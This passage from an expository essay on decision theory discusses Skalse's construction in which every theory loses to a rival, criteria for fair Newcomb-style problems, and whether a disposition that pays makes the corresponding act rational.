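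The assumption that XDT always permits something excludes a few theories, such as Jeffrey's proposal to choose only ratifiable options, because some problems have no ratifiable options. Skalse regards such a theory as unsatisfactory, and notes that a refinement called lexical ratificationism always permits at least one act, so the recipe applies to it.

### The same boxes for everyone

Newcomb's problem requires someone to predict what a particular agent will do, and critics sometimes doubt that anyone could. In DP(XDT), the organiser only has to compute what XDT permits, so they can fill the box without knowing who will choose. Skalse points out that this computation must be possible if anyone can use XDT. Omega did much the same when it simulated a TDT agent and then offered the boxes to anyone who came.

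This also removes the usual defence of CDT. When challenged that one-boxers are richer, causal decision theorists reply that the predictor gave one-boxers a full box and two-boxers an empty one. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, distinguishes doing well because of one's opportunities from doing well because of one's decisions. *Newcomb University* lists a version of the defence for an agent who chooses an electric shock. If every outcome typically available to agents like her involves a shock, picking an ordinary shock over a worse one is no embarrassment. Opponents can answer by defining "available" differently.

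In DP(XDT), the opaque box has the same contents for every agent, so nobody can object that the agents had unequal opportunities. If XDT permits taking only the transparent box, its follower leaves behind $2,000 that she could have taken. Equal opportunities are hard to arrange when a predictor responds to each agent. Wells presents his example as a problem in which EDT agents end up poorer than CDT agents despite equal opportunities, but *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* denies that it is one. Skalse makes opportunities equal by having the contents depend on a theory instead of on the person choosing.

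### Can a theory advise anything about its own box?

The recipe assumes that XDT gives settled advice about DP(XDT). This is doubtful for CDT, because its advice changes once the agent works out what it is. A CDT agent can't affect what is in the opaque box, so she should take it if she thinks it more than 50% likely to be full. But if she works out that CDT permits only the transparent box, she knows that the opaque one holds $2,000, so she should take it. If she works out that CDT permits the opaque box, she knows that it is empty, so she should leave it.

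Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, study a problem with the same structure. The safe option pays ½ for certain. The other pays 1 if the agent's own program, run on this problem, chooses the safe option, and nothing otherwise. Multiplying these payoffs by $2,000 gives the amounts in Skalse's boxes. They show that a logically omniscient agent, who knows everything that follows logically from her situation, including her own choice, cannot both choose deterministically and always take the option she knows to be worth more. This is because whichever option she knew she would choose, the other would be worth more.

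Their solution is to drop the assumption of omniscience and judge an agent by what she learns over many rounds. In each round she estimates what she will earn and considers hypotheses, each of which pairs a recommended act with a promised reward. Her estimates must not be too high on average in the long run. If a hypothesis's promised reward exceeds her estimate, she can keep rejecting it only if the rewards fell short when she tested it. The safe option always yields its promised ½, so she must come to expect at least ½ and to earn it on average, which she can do only by taking the safe option. An agent of this kind therefore settles on an answer, but she still never collects the 1 that an agent running a different program could have collected.

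*Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice* (Gaifman 1999) describes an older, related case. Adam may take one or both of two boxes that each contain $10, and a trustworthy Mr Z promises him a $100 bonus if he acts irrationally. Taking one box looks irrational, but doing it to get the bonus would be rational, so it would forfeit the bonus. Taking both boxes to get the bonus fails in the same way. Gaifman concludes that a rational Adam must leave the promise out of his deliberations and take both boxes, for $20. He grants that someone who took one box on a whim, believing it the worse choice, would get the bonus and leave with $110.

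An XDT agent, too, could ignore the organiser's rule and judge the opaque box on other grounds. She would avoid the circularity but still come second. If XDT then permitted her to take the opaque box, it would be empty, and if XDT forbade it, she would leave $2,000 behind.

### Is it a fair comparison?

One of three objections Skalse considers is that DP(XDT) is unfair. He replies that the problem is winnable, since a better act is available, and that it doesn't pay agents according to the theory they follow. An XDT follower who disobeyed her theory and took the full opaque box would keep the $2,000. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) cite Skalse in a footnote to *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, where they concede that any theory earns less than some rival in a problem that rewards agents simply for using the rival. They accept his conclusion, but the problem they describe is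 cruder than DP(XDT), where an agent's theory affects her winnings only through the box she takes. The rule in DP(XDT) still singles out XDT, and whether that makes the problem unfair depends on how one defines fairness.

It is also possible to deny that the two agents face the same problem. Skalse distinguishes three kinds of equivalence between decision situations:

| Kind | What must match | Do XDT and YDT followers match in DP(XDT)? |
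|---|---|---|
| Physical | The possible states and acts, their consequences, and the value of each outcome | Yes |
| Experiential | What the agents observe before they choose | Yes |
| Epistemic | The probability the agents give to every proposition when they choose | Not if they know which theory they follow |

An agent who knows she follows XDT will treat her taking the opaque box as evidence that XDT permits taking it, and therefore that the box is empty. A YDT follower will not make this inference, so the two agents are in different epistemic situations. If only epistemically equivalent situations count as the same problem, XDT hasn't lost to YDT in any problem they share.

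As Skalse observes, this standard would also prevent us from saying that one-boxers do better than two-boxers at the same problem. If an EDT agent and a CDT agent face Newcomb's problem and each knows her own theory, each can predict her choice and infer what the predictor put in the opaque box, so their epistemic states differ. This objection is most serious for defenders of FDT, since their main argument compares winnings. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* notes that Yudkowsky and Soares take an FDT agent to be certain that she follows FDT, so she could never be in the same epistemic state as a CDT agent who knows that she follows CDT.

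Taken literally, the standard is too strict to use, because two agents who know that they follow different theories disagree about the proposition "I follow XDT" even when they are choosing between $1 and $2. *Coherent Care* suggests a weaker test, in which we can compare two decision procedures on a problem that is "calibrated" for both, meaning that each agent's expectations match what actually happens. DP(XDT) can pass this test. If XDT permits only the transparent box, its follower correctly expects $1,000 and YDT's follower correctly expects $2,000. Calibration excludes cases where agents lose because someone misinformed them, and those cases seem to be the legitimate part of the complaint.

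The remaining response is that XDT chooses rightly even though YDT earns more, just as it can be irrational to buy a lottery ticket that turns out to win. Skalse thinks the lottery comparison is imperfect, because an agent in DP(XDT) has enough information to determine what is in the box. But he allows that XDT could be right to recommend the transparent box, since its followers then get $1,000 and would get nothing if it recommended the opaque one. He is bothered that the YDT follower who takes the $2,000 doesn't seem to be making a mistake either. The rational act would then depend on which theory one already follows, and he suspects this amounts to saying that the agents face different problems.

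This is less mysterious given a distinction MacAskill draws in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, where he complains that "gets the most utility" could be a judgement about acts, agents or decision procedures. If XDT forbids taking the opaque box, taking it is the better act for both agents, because there is $2,000 inside. Forbidding it is also the better advice for XDT to give, because the box would have been empty if XDT had permitted taking it. Both statements are true whichever theory one follows. They conflict only if the best procedure must always recommend the best act, and no version of XDT can meet that requirement in DP(XDT).

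### What "best policy" means for UDT

Suppose the organiser builds the problem against UDT, using the prior of the agent who is about to choose. The agent treats the organiser's calculation as another run of her own. If her policy were to take the opaque box, UDT would permit that choice and the box would be empty. Taking the transparent box gets her $1,000, so she takes it and leaves $2,000 in the opaque box. An FDT agent does the same.

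"Best policy" here means the best output for the computation, wherever anyone runs it. If we instead hold the organiser's calculation fixed and ask what this one agent should do, the best policy is to take the opaque box. Cooper and colleagues give another example in which the two meanings recommend different choices. An agent may pay $1 for one of two boxes or buy neither, after a predictor has simulated her. Suppose the predictor put $3 in each box that the simulated agent didn't buy. If the real agent always chooses as the simulated one did, any box she buys is empty, so the best policy *ex ante* is to buy nothing. But if we hold fixed that the simulated agent bought nothing, both boxes are full and the real agent could gain $2 by buying one. If the real and simulated agents could toss separate coins, the best policy would be to buy a box at random, which would win the $3 half the time,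 for an average gain of 50 cents.

Two claims are therefore easy to confuse:

- For every theory, there is a problem in which followers of some other theory earn more.
- For every theory, there is a problem in which some policy open to the agent is better, by her own prior, than the one she follows.

Skalse's argument supports only the former. A UDT agent who calculates correctly has already compared every policy her computation could output and picked the best by her prior. She could get the $2,000 only by taking the opaque box while UDT forbade agents like her to take it, and she can't do that by following UDT. *Coherent Care* describes a different limit. It says that UDT defines an optimal procedure for each calibrated problem, but no single procedure that is optimal for all of them, because the agent has to supply her own prior. That is why the recipe has to mention the prior when it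 is aimed at UDT.

Losing in a problem of this kind also doesn't show that one theory is worse than another. A UDT agent and an EDT agent could each face both the problem built against UDT and the one built against EDT. The EDT agent takes the transparent box in the problem built against EDT, because taking the opaque box would be evidence that EDT permits taking it, and therefore that the box is empty.

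| Agent | Problem built against UDT | Problem built against EDT | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| UDT | $1,000 | $2,000 | $3,000 |
| EDT | $2,000 | $1,000 | $3,000 |

Each theory wins the problem built against the other. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, argues that EDT agents getting rich in Newcomb's problem doesn't vindicate EDT, because their success doesn't generalise. This objection is stronger against YDT, which Skalse defines only for the one problem it has to win.

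### When a better policy really was open

An agent sometimes does worse, by her own estimate, than she could have, as when the TDT traveller pays Ann even though Bob is nine times as likely to come. Oesterheld and Conitzer construct another such case for CDT. They present it as a more serious failing than earning less than a rival, because the agent could have walked away without losing anything.

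A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take at most one. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, so a box he buys contains $3 a quarter of the time and he loses an average of 25 cents, which is why an EDT buyer declines. A CDT buyer treats the contents as already settled. At most one box can be empty, so he must think at least one of them is at least 50% likely to contain $3. He expects that box to be worth at least $1.50, so he buys it.

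He would lose money for certain if the seller came to him the day before, with the boxes already filled, and offered to call off the sale for 20 cents. He can foresee that he will buy a box tomorrow and expects to lose 25 cents on it, so he pays. He can't bind himself in advance, but he could refuse both today's offer and tomorrow's and lose nothing. By his own estimate today, that policy is better than the one he follows. Oesterheld and Conitzer add a practical worry. Nobody has much reason to set up Newcomb's problem, but anyone who can predict CDT agents slightly better than chance has a reason to sell them boxes.

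UDT agents do not lose money here, because refusing is the best policy according to their prior. To exploit them, a seller would need a problem in which their best policy loses money even though refusing costs nothing. No such problem exists if refusing is always among the policies they compare.

### The $9 rock

The forum post *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* uses a game to reach a conclusion like Skalse's. LDT, or logical decision theory, is another name for the family that includes TDT, UDT and FDT. In the game, two players each name a whole number of dollars, at least $1. If the numbers add up to $10 or less, each player gets the amount they named. Otherwise, both get nothing.

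According to the post, an LDT player always demands $9 from a CDT player, who settles for $1. Arbital's *Ultimatum Game* explains the reasoning for a version in which one player proposes a split and the other accepts or rejects it. The LDT player rejects anything under $9, and a CDT or EDT proposer who foresees this can only offer her $9. But an LDT player who faces a rock with "$9" painted on it is in the CDT player's position. The painted number won't change, so she asks for $1.

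The post then generalises to any player X. There are two possibilities:

- X always asks for $1 when facing the $9 rock. In a game against a copy of X, X can then average at most $5, because the two copies are in symmetrical positions and share at most $10. The rock would get $9 from the same opponent.
- X sometimes asks the $9 rock for more than $1. It gets nothing when it does, so it averages less than $1, while a rock with "$1" painted on it would get $1 every time.

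So every player does worse than some rock in some game. The proof works only if X can tell a natural rock from a player who imitates one. An LDT player who builds a robot to demand $9, or turns herself into one, gets nothing, because her opponent knows she had a choice. One commenter concluded that the game is unfair, since the payoff depends on how a player arrives at her demand. The post's author answered that playing against one's own copy is a reasonable test, and proposed admitting a player to the comparison only if games against that player count as fair. The proof then works for every admitted player, provided the rocks are admitted too.

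Other commenters suggested that LDT players should accept unfair demands only some of the time. If X asks the $9 rock for $1 with a probability just under 5/9 and otherwise asks for more, the rock averages slightly less than $5, so nobody gains by sending a rock instead of playing fairly. X then averages less than 56 cents against the $9 rock and loses to the $1 rock, which gets $1. If nobody sent the $9 rock, X gives up about 44 cents for nothing, and always asking for $1 would have been the better policy. But if people often send rocks to players who give in, according to X's prior, refusing some of the time may be worth the lost money. Losing this one game therefore doesn't show that X chose a worse policy by its own prior.

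### Boxes filled by the agent's own beliefs

Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, proves a related result about an agent's predictions of her own choices. He divides the agent into Emma, who forms beliefs, and Dan, who makes decisions. Emma isn't certain what Dan will do. Dan must choose one of n opaque boxes. Omega has the same data and prior as Emma, so it can work out the probability she gives to each of his choices. It puts the prize in the lowest-numbered box that she gives Dan a probability of at most 1/n of choosing. There is always such a box, because the probabilities add up to 1.

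Emma knows the rule, so she knows where the prize is. But with n boxes, she must also think that Dan has at most a 1/n chance of taking the one with the prize. With ten boxes, she is at least 90% confident that he will miss it. Suppose there are three boxes and she gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which puts the prize in box 2. If she decides that Dan will surely realise this, and raises box 2 to 0.9 and lowers the others to 0.05 each, Omega's calculation changes too and the prize is in box 1.

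In the earlier ten-box problem, Omega simulated a TDT agent, and a CDT agent could win the prize. Here Omega uses the player's own beliefs, so the result holds whichever theory Dan follows. It requires Emma to be a Bayesian who gives every box some chance of being chosen and is convinced that Omega shares her data and prior. If she is only nearly convinced, the bound is slightly weaker.

If Emma's probabilities match Dan's real tendencies, his best policy is to choose evenly among the boxes, as it was for the TDT agent with ten boxes. Even then he would take a wrong box n − 1 times in n, so the theorem doesn't show that he has missed a better policy.

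Hoang notes that the theorem doesn't apply to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised learning agent. AIXI's framework assumes that the reward for an act never depends on how likely the agent thought she was to perform it, and Omega exploits that dependence. Hoang considers the assumption unrealistic for any agent whose world contains others who can study her. He concludes that a decision procedure can often choose the act with the highest expected reward but can't guarantee doing so. He compares this to the no-free-lunch theorems about learning, which suggest that no single property identifies the good learning algorithms. He leaves open what one should ask of a good decision procedure instead.

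## Which of these cases are fair tests?

A driver who openly rescues only refusers is as fair a test as an ordinary driver, because any traveller can get the lift by being ready to refuse him. The other cases are harder to classify. Bob and Nomega base their rewards on what the agent would do in a situation she isn't in, which some definitions of fairness forbid. The setups of the simulated-TDT problem and DP(XDT) don't depend on who is playing, so they pass most definitions, even though the followers of one theory always come second. To exclude those two, we would need a rule against building a theory into a problem, which is hard to state precisely.

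### Rewarding a way of thinking

Everyone in this debate accepts that some tests are unfair. In an extreme example from Yudkowsky, a superintelligence shows a parent two boxes, A with $1,000 and B with $2,000. It will kill her three-year-old daughter unless she chooses between them by alphabetical order. It can read her thoughts, so taking box A in order to save the child doesn't count. An agent who could rewrite her own code should make herself choose alphabetically for the occasion, and Yudkowsky would think poorly of a theory that told her not to. But this doesn't make alphabetical order a good way to make decisions.

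Yudkowsky and Soares use a milder version called "alphabetical decision theory", which picks the act whose description comes first in the alphabet. It does badly in most problems, but it wins if a reliable predictor rewards the agents who follow it and punishes everyone else.

TDT can lose in the same way. Suppose a predictor offers the two boxes of Newcomb's problem but fills box B only for agents who don't follow TDT. (Yudkowsky imagines a predictor with a "burning, fiery hatred" for the followers of some one-boxing theory Q.)

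| | Follows TDT | Follows another theory |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Everyone, including the TDT agent, takes both boxes here because the predictor ignores what anyone chooses. The TDT agent leaves with a million dollars less than the others, but no choice of hers could have changed that, so her loss isn't evidence about how well she chooses.

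Causal decision theorists make the same complaint about Newcomb's problem, where they think the predictor rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor punishes two-boxers, not rational agents. Someone who predictably takes one box because "one-box" comes before "two-box" alphabetically gets the million too. They argue that an agent may have no say in which decision procedure she runs, but that it is much stranger to claim she has no say in what she chooses. They add that we can explain a theory's isolated success by saying "this problem rewards irrationality" only if we already know that the theory is bad. Alphabetical decision theory fails almost everywhere else, whereas the two sides dispute whether one-boxing is rational.

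### Decision-determined problems

Yudkowsky first calls a problem fair if he would think an agent less rational for doing worse in it than other agents do. This definition can't settle an argument about rationality, because people who disagree about which agents are rational will also disagree about which problems are fair. He then gives a definition that doesn't mention rationality. A problem is *decision-determined* if all agents who make the same decision get the same payoff, or the same chances of each payoff, however they reached that decision.

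A record of past results can't establish this. Yudkowsky imagines that everyone who took vaccine A was ill for a week, while the few who took vaccine B were ill for a month. People with a certain gene would have been ill for only a day with vaccine B, but by coincidence none of them took it. Judging from the record, only the choice of vaccine seems to matter, when the gene matters too. He therefore applies the definition to the rules that generate the payoffs. At every step, the only property of the agent that those rules may refer to is her choice in a decision she faces at some point in the problem.

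Newcomb's problem meets this definition. Its rules refer to the agent's choice twice, when the predictor fills box B or leaves it empty and when the agent takes her boxes. Nozick's original version doesn't meet the definition, as Yudkowsky notes, because in a footnote the predictor leaves box B empty for anyone who decides by tossing a coin. A coin-tosser who takes only box B therefore gets less than someone who reasoned her way to the same choice.

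A predictor who goes by nationality also fails. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill points out that someone could predict choices fairly well just by knowing that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. If they took both boxes, a Scot would then find box B full and an English person would find it empty.

Yudkowsky contrasts these problems with a narrower class, *action-determined* problems, whose rules may refer only to what the agent has already done. This excludes predictors who respond to what the agent will do, but allows those who go only by her past behaviour, such as a driver who looks up her reputation. A causal decision theorist could defend the narrower class by saying that the purpose of a decision is to bring about its effects. On this view, rewarding someone for a decision she hasn't yet made is as arbitrary as rewarding her for believing that the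 sky is green.

Yudkowsky answers with Parfit's Hitchhiker, where the driver has no opinion about rationality and only wants his money. People guess at one another's intentions all the time, and a theory of choice has to account for that. Yudkowsky also argues that a decision-determined problem uses no more information about the agent than an action-determined one. The agent's choices determine the payoff in both, and the only difference is that someone may have foreseen those choices in the decision-determined problem.

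Yudkowsky concedes that a real hitchhiker's problem isn't purely decision-determined, because some people blush more easily than others and some wrongly believe that they will pay. But the driver still responds partly to what the traveller would do, and Yudkowsky thinks this is enough to cause a problem for CDT.

Yudkowsky and Soares give a shorter, informal definition, in which a problem is fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour "in the dilemma at hand". They accept that FDT can lose in unfair problems, such as one where a mind reader gives $1,000,000 to anyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, or to anyone who follows EDT. They say they could not construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival theory.

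### Four criteria

These definitions, together with the cases that cause trouble for them, suggest four possible criteria:

- **Acts only:** payoffs depend only on what the agent actually does.
- **Acts and forecasts:** payoffs may also depend on forecasts of the choices she faces in the problem.
- **Whole policies:** payoffs may also depend on what she would do in other possible situations.
- **No built-in theory:** payoffs may depend on whole policies, but the rules may not compute what a particular theory recommends.

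The table applies them to the earlier cases, with Newcomb's problem and the box left empty for TDT agents included for comparison.

| Case | Acts only | Acts and forecasts | Whole policies | No built-in theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Unfair | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Box B left empty for TDT agents | Unfair | Unfair | Unfair | Unfair |
| Known inverted driver | Unfair | Fair | Fair | Fair |
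| Bob, who rewards refusing Ann | Unfair | Depends on where the problem ends | Fair | Fair |
| Nomega | Unfair | Depends on where the problem ends | Fair | Fair |
| Simulated-TDT problem | Fair | Fair | Fair | Unfair |
| DP(XDT) | Fair | Fair | Fair | Unfair |

The known inverted driver gets the same verdicts as Newcomb's predictor. He differs from an ordinary driver only in which choice he rewards, so there is no reason for a criterion to allow ordinary drivers but forbid him.

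### Choices the agent never faces

Yudkowsky's definition allows the rules to refer only to decisions that the agent definitely faces. When Bob comes, the traveller never has to decide whether to pay Ann, so Bob seems to fail this test. He also seems to fail Yudkowsky and Soares's test, since he rewards the traveller for how she would behave in a different dilemma.

But it isn't clear where one dilemma ends and another begins. Suppose the traveller knows that Ann will come with probability q and Bob otherwise. If we describe this as a single problem, she may have to choose within it whether to pay Ann. If we describe it as two problems, Bob is punishing her for what she would do in the other one. The payoffs and probabilities are the same under both descriptions, so whether the test seems fair depends only on how we divide up the story.

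The requirement that the agent definitely face the decision also excludes cases that Yudkowsky wants to keep. In Parfit's Hitchhiker, an ordinary driver leaves an agent in the desert if she would refuse to pay in town, so that agent never gets to make the choice. Taken literally, the definition rules out this case even with a perfect driver, though Yudkowsky treats that version as covered. It also rules out the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where a two-boxer never sees the full box, and counterfactual mugging, where nobody asks the agent for money after heads. Anyone who thinks these are fair tests needs the whole-policies criterion, which also admits Bob and Nomega.

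The Nomega case could still fail the other half of Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, which requires the agent to have accurate beliefs. If a fair lottery decided whether Omega or Nomega would exist, an agent who gave each a prior probability of one half would be right, and a UDT agent would have no grounds to call the test unfair. If Nomega is in the agent's prior only because she couldn't rule it out, it is hard to say what would make the prior accurate. Her refusal to pay Omega may then be a fault of the prior rather than of UDT.

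### Problems that never look at the player

The simulated-TDT problem and DP(XDT) pass even the acts-only criterion, because the boxes hold the same amounts no matter who is choosing, as Skalse stresses for DP(XDT). The criterion is strict enough to exclude Newcomb's problem, but it still admits a problem in which TDT agents earn less than CDT agents.

This conflicts with two of Yudkowsky's claims. One is that no agent can outperform a CDT agent in an action-determined problem. DP(CDT) appears to be action-determined, yet if CDT gives any settled advice there, a rival theory can do better. The other is that in decision-determined problems, no one can systematically outperform Gloria, an imaginary agent who knows the payoff of each decision and always makes the best one. But suppose Omega simulates Gloria and fills box B only if the simulation takes just that box. Gloria can't know what she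 would get for taking both boxes unless she knows whether box B is full, which depends on her decision. The argument assumes that she knows the payoffs before she chooses, but in this problem she can't.

A defender of TDT could object that these problems do treat players differently. The vaccine example showed that we should ask what *would* happen to anyone who made a given choice, not just what did happen to those who made it. If a TDT agent took both boxes, the simulated agent would have taken both too, and the TDT agent would get $1,000. A CDT agent who takes both gets $1,001,000. On this view, following TDT is like having the gene that changes a vaccine's effects.

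A causal decision theorist would answer that the simulation has already finished, so if the TDT agent took both boxes now, she would get $1,001,000 like anyone else. Each side is using its own theory's account of what depends on a choice, which is what they disagree about. The definition was supposed to let us compare theories without first deciding which is right, but it can't do that here. The causal decision theorist also has no grounds, by her own standards, for calling DP(CDT) unfair, since she thinks her choice can't affect the organiser's calculation.

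### Keeping theories out of the problem

The last criterion excludes both problems by forbidding rules that compute what a particular theory recommends. But a computation can be equivalent to a theory without naming it. Suppose an organiser leaves the opaque box empty if the policy with the highest expected value by the player's prior would take it. This rule uses UDT's definition without naming UDT. An organiser could also run a long program that no one recognises as a version of TDT. We can't solve this by checking every program, because no general method can determine whether two programs always give the same output.

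A ban on everything equivalent to a theory would exclude too much, including Newcomb's problem when the player is a TDT agent, since a predictor who simulates her is running TDT. Letting the rules run only the player's own decision procedure would still exclude a prisoner's dilemma against a TDT opponent and Dai's three-player game. A good test of decision theories should include such situations, because agents often have to deal with others who reason by some theory.

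MacAskill doubts that there is any fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign whenever ours shows none, and no sign whenever ours shows a minus. It might work out each sum and then negate the answer, or it might do the same calculation as ours in a country where people use a minus sign for positive numbers. He thinks which algorithm it runs depends on how we interpret the display. If he is right, there may be no fact about whether a given problem contains a computation of TDT.

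This is a more serious problem for FDT than for the criterion, because an FDT agent can't choose at all until she knows which parts of the world depend on her own computation. If FDT's defenders can explain how she knows this, they can use the same explanation to identify decision problems that have a theory built in. Otherwise FDT is incomplete, and whether its tests are fair hardly matters.

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest another approach in a footnote. They imagine a game in which someone has a copy of Fiona, their example FDT agent, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses this game, while Carl, who follows CDT, might win. They propose comparing Fiona's result in this game with Carl's in a game that uses a copy of Carl.

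Giving each agent the version of a problem built around her own theory works well when the problem names the theory openly. In the two-box simulation problem, a TDT agent gets $1,000,000 when Omega simulates TDT, while a CDT agent gets $1,000 when Omega simulates CDT. With ten boxes, neither can have more than a 10% chance of winning her own version. In Skalse's problem, neither can get more than $1,000. CDT agents here lose the clear advantage they had when only TDT was built into the problem. But Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they don't know how to swap the theories in general. We have to find the theory in the problem before we can replace it, so an unlabelled computation still causes difficulty.

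### Does the boundary protect a favoured theory?

A critic could object that each side defines fair problems as the ones its own theory wins. Yudkowsky's account seems to invite this objection, because he says that CDT fits action-determined problems as a key fits a lock, and he designs Gloria to fit decision-determined problems in the same way. The critic could ask why TDT's defenders may choose a class of problems that suits their theory if CDT's defenders may not.

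One reply is that every action-determined problem is also decision-determined, and Yudkowsky intends TDT to give the same answers as CDT in action-determined problems. Judging theories on all decision-determined problems therefore adds tests without removing any that CDT passes, whereas a defender of CDT has to exclude Newcomb's problem.

This is a good reply, but it doesn't justify limiting fair tests to decision-determined problems. The class of problems whose outcomes may depend on the agent's whole policy is wider, and it favours UDT over TDT. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude problems that punish an agent for her behaviour in a different problem, but a version of FDT that chooses whole policies has less need to exclude them. If the agent knows how likely she is to meet the mind reader who rewards two-boxing, she can weigh that reward against the others, as the UDT traveller does with Bob.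 She may still do worse than a CDT agent when she meets the mind reader, but no other policy would have had higher expected utility under her prior.

The rule against built-in theories is harder to defend in this way, because it narrows the class of fair problems. It removes problems that FDT loses, as the critic would expect from someone protecting FDT. The rule's defenders can point out that it also removes DP(CDT) and DP(EDT), and that it keeps other problems that CDT loses. For example, the seller who profits from CDT buyers fills her boxes by predicting what each buyer will take, so she doesn't need to compute what any theory recommends.

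They can also say that DP(XDT) is useless for ranking theories, since every theory comes second in the version built against it. But if we exclude a problem because no theory could win every version of it, the claim that FDT wins every fair problem becomes partly true by definition. The more modest claim that doesn't depend on this exclusion is that FDT agents tend to end up with more than CDT agents in Newcomb's problem and Parfit's Hitchhiker, where the reward depends on a forecast of the player's own choice.

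## Does a disposition that pays make the act rational?

A beneficial disposition makes the act rational only if an act's rationality derives from that of the disposition behind it, which the two sides dispute. Both sides agree that a traveller who would pay an ordinary driver does better than one who would refuse. Defenders of TDT, UDT and FDT conclude that paying is rational. Their critics reply that irrationality is sometimes useful, and that the driver happens to reward it. Inverted predictors show that, on the defenders' view, whether an act is rational can depend on a predictor the agent never met, but this doesn't refute that view.

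### From success to rationality

The philosopher David Gauthier gave the argument from success its best-known academic form in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He compared people who always do what is best for themselves with people who keep their agreements, even when breaking one would benefit them more. Since others can often tell the two apart, agreement-keepers get more chances to cooperate and end up better off. Gauthier concluded that it is rational to be an agreement-keeper, and therefore rational to keep the agreement when the time comes.

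In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Yudkowsky starts from the principle that rational agents should win. He would look first at who leaves with the most money and work out from them what is reasonable, whereas most philosophers decide what is reasonable and then ask whether reasonable people get rich. He adds the restriction that Omega must reward the choice itself and not some "ritual of cognition". Newcomb's problem meets this restriction, so he sees no excuse for a two-boxer who leaves with $1,000.

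He also gives a case with higher stakes, in which the agent's daughter is dying, box A holds a serum with a 20% chance of curing her, and box B may hold one with a 95% chance. He thinks a parent who wished that taking only box B were reasonable should change her idea of what is reasonable.

Both arguments have three steps:

1. Agents disposed to act in a certain way tend to do better than others.
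2. It is therefore rational to have that disposition.
3. It is therefore rational to perform the act when the occasion arises.

Critics can accept the first two steps and dispute the last, which goes from the disposition being beneficial to the act being rational. The forum post *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* says that nobody denies that one-boxers are better off on average, but that decision theory isn't about what kind of agent to be.

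### How irrationality can pay

Parfit attacked that step with a case he took from the economist Thomas Schelling. An armed robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man expects the robber to kill the whole family even if he opens it, since they could identify the robber. So he takes a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a short time. Threats no longer influence him, so the robber has nothing to gain by making them. Taking the drug was rational, but Parfit saw no reason to call the man's crazy behaviour under its influence rational too.

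Allan Gibbard and William Harper made a similar point about Newcomb's problem in 1978. They argued that if someone predicts behaviour well and richly rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich. David Lewis added that two-boxers never had a chance at the million, because the predictor had reserved it for people who would choose irrationally.

The causal decision theorist James Joyce, whom Yudkowsky quotes, imagines a conversation between Rachel, who takes the extra $1,000, and Irene, who leaves it and is rich. Rachel admits that she would have been better off as Irene's type. But she wishes for Irene's options, which doesn't commit her to approving of Irene's choice. Yudkowsky answers that Rachel could have chosen as Irene did, so Irene's choice is the only thing Rachel can envy.

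Chappell, in *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, thinks this misdescribes Rachel's wish. Rachel would most like to have a one-boxer's disposition while the predictor is examining her, and then to surprise everyone by taking both boxes. She would then be like the refuser whom the driver misread and rescued.

### Opposite predictors, opposite acts

If a reward for a disposition were enough to justify the act, an inverted predictor would justify the opposite act. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog uses such a predictor against FDT in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, an essay published by the end of June 2026. As in the Inverse Newcomb's Problem, the predictor gives the million to people who would take both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. He expects FDT's defenders to call this unfair, and replies that Newcomb's problem also ties people's winnings to their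 judgement about a decision problem.

This isn't yet a contradiction, because a traveller can pay ordinary drivers and refuse to pay inverted ones.

The argument from success is harder to defend in the case of Ann and Bob. Suppose Ann occasionally misreads a face, so even a refuser sometimes gets a ride from her. Two travellers are in the same town after a ride from Ann, and paying her would cost each of them $1,000 and bring no further benefit. On the first traveller's road, Ann was nine times as likely to come as Bob, who rewards people for refusing to pay her. On the second traveller's road, the odds were reversed. The argument from success implies that the first traveller should pay and the second should refuse.

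An umbrella is worth carrying because it may still rain, whereas Bob can no longer do anything for either traveller. So a defender who says that rational choice always depends on probabilities needs a further assumption to get opposite verdicts. The defender has to assume that a traveller should go on valuing her act by the prior after she knows who came. Someone who rejects that assumption can agree about which disposition was more useful on each road and still say that both travellers should keep their money.

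*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a forum post in reply to Bentham's Bulldog, disputes the claim that FDT loses to the inverted predictor. In the case, which it calls "Newcomb's Revenge", the agent can take or leave $1,000, and she also gets $1,000,000 if a simulation of her takes the $1,000 in an ordinary Newcomb's problem. If the simulated agent knows she may be part of Newcomb's Revenge, both agents take the money under FDT, and the real one gets $1,001,000. FDT loses only if the simulated agent wrongly believes she is in an ordinary Newcomb's problem.

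The post then argues that if we allow this kind of deception, we must also allow its mirror image, "Newcomb's Apology", which pays the million to agents whose simulations would *leave* the $1,000.

| Agent | Newcomb's problem | Revenge with deception | Apology with deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows FDT | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Follows CDT | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If Revenge and Apology are equally likely, together they add the same amount to each agent's score. The scores then differ only because of Newcomb's problem, so FDT wins. The weak point is the assumption that the two are equally likely, which rests on the same appeal to symmetry that Nesov made about Nomega.

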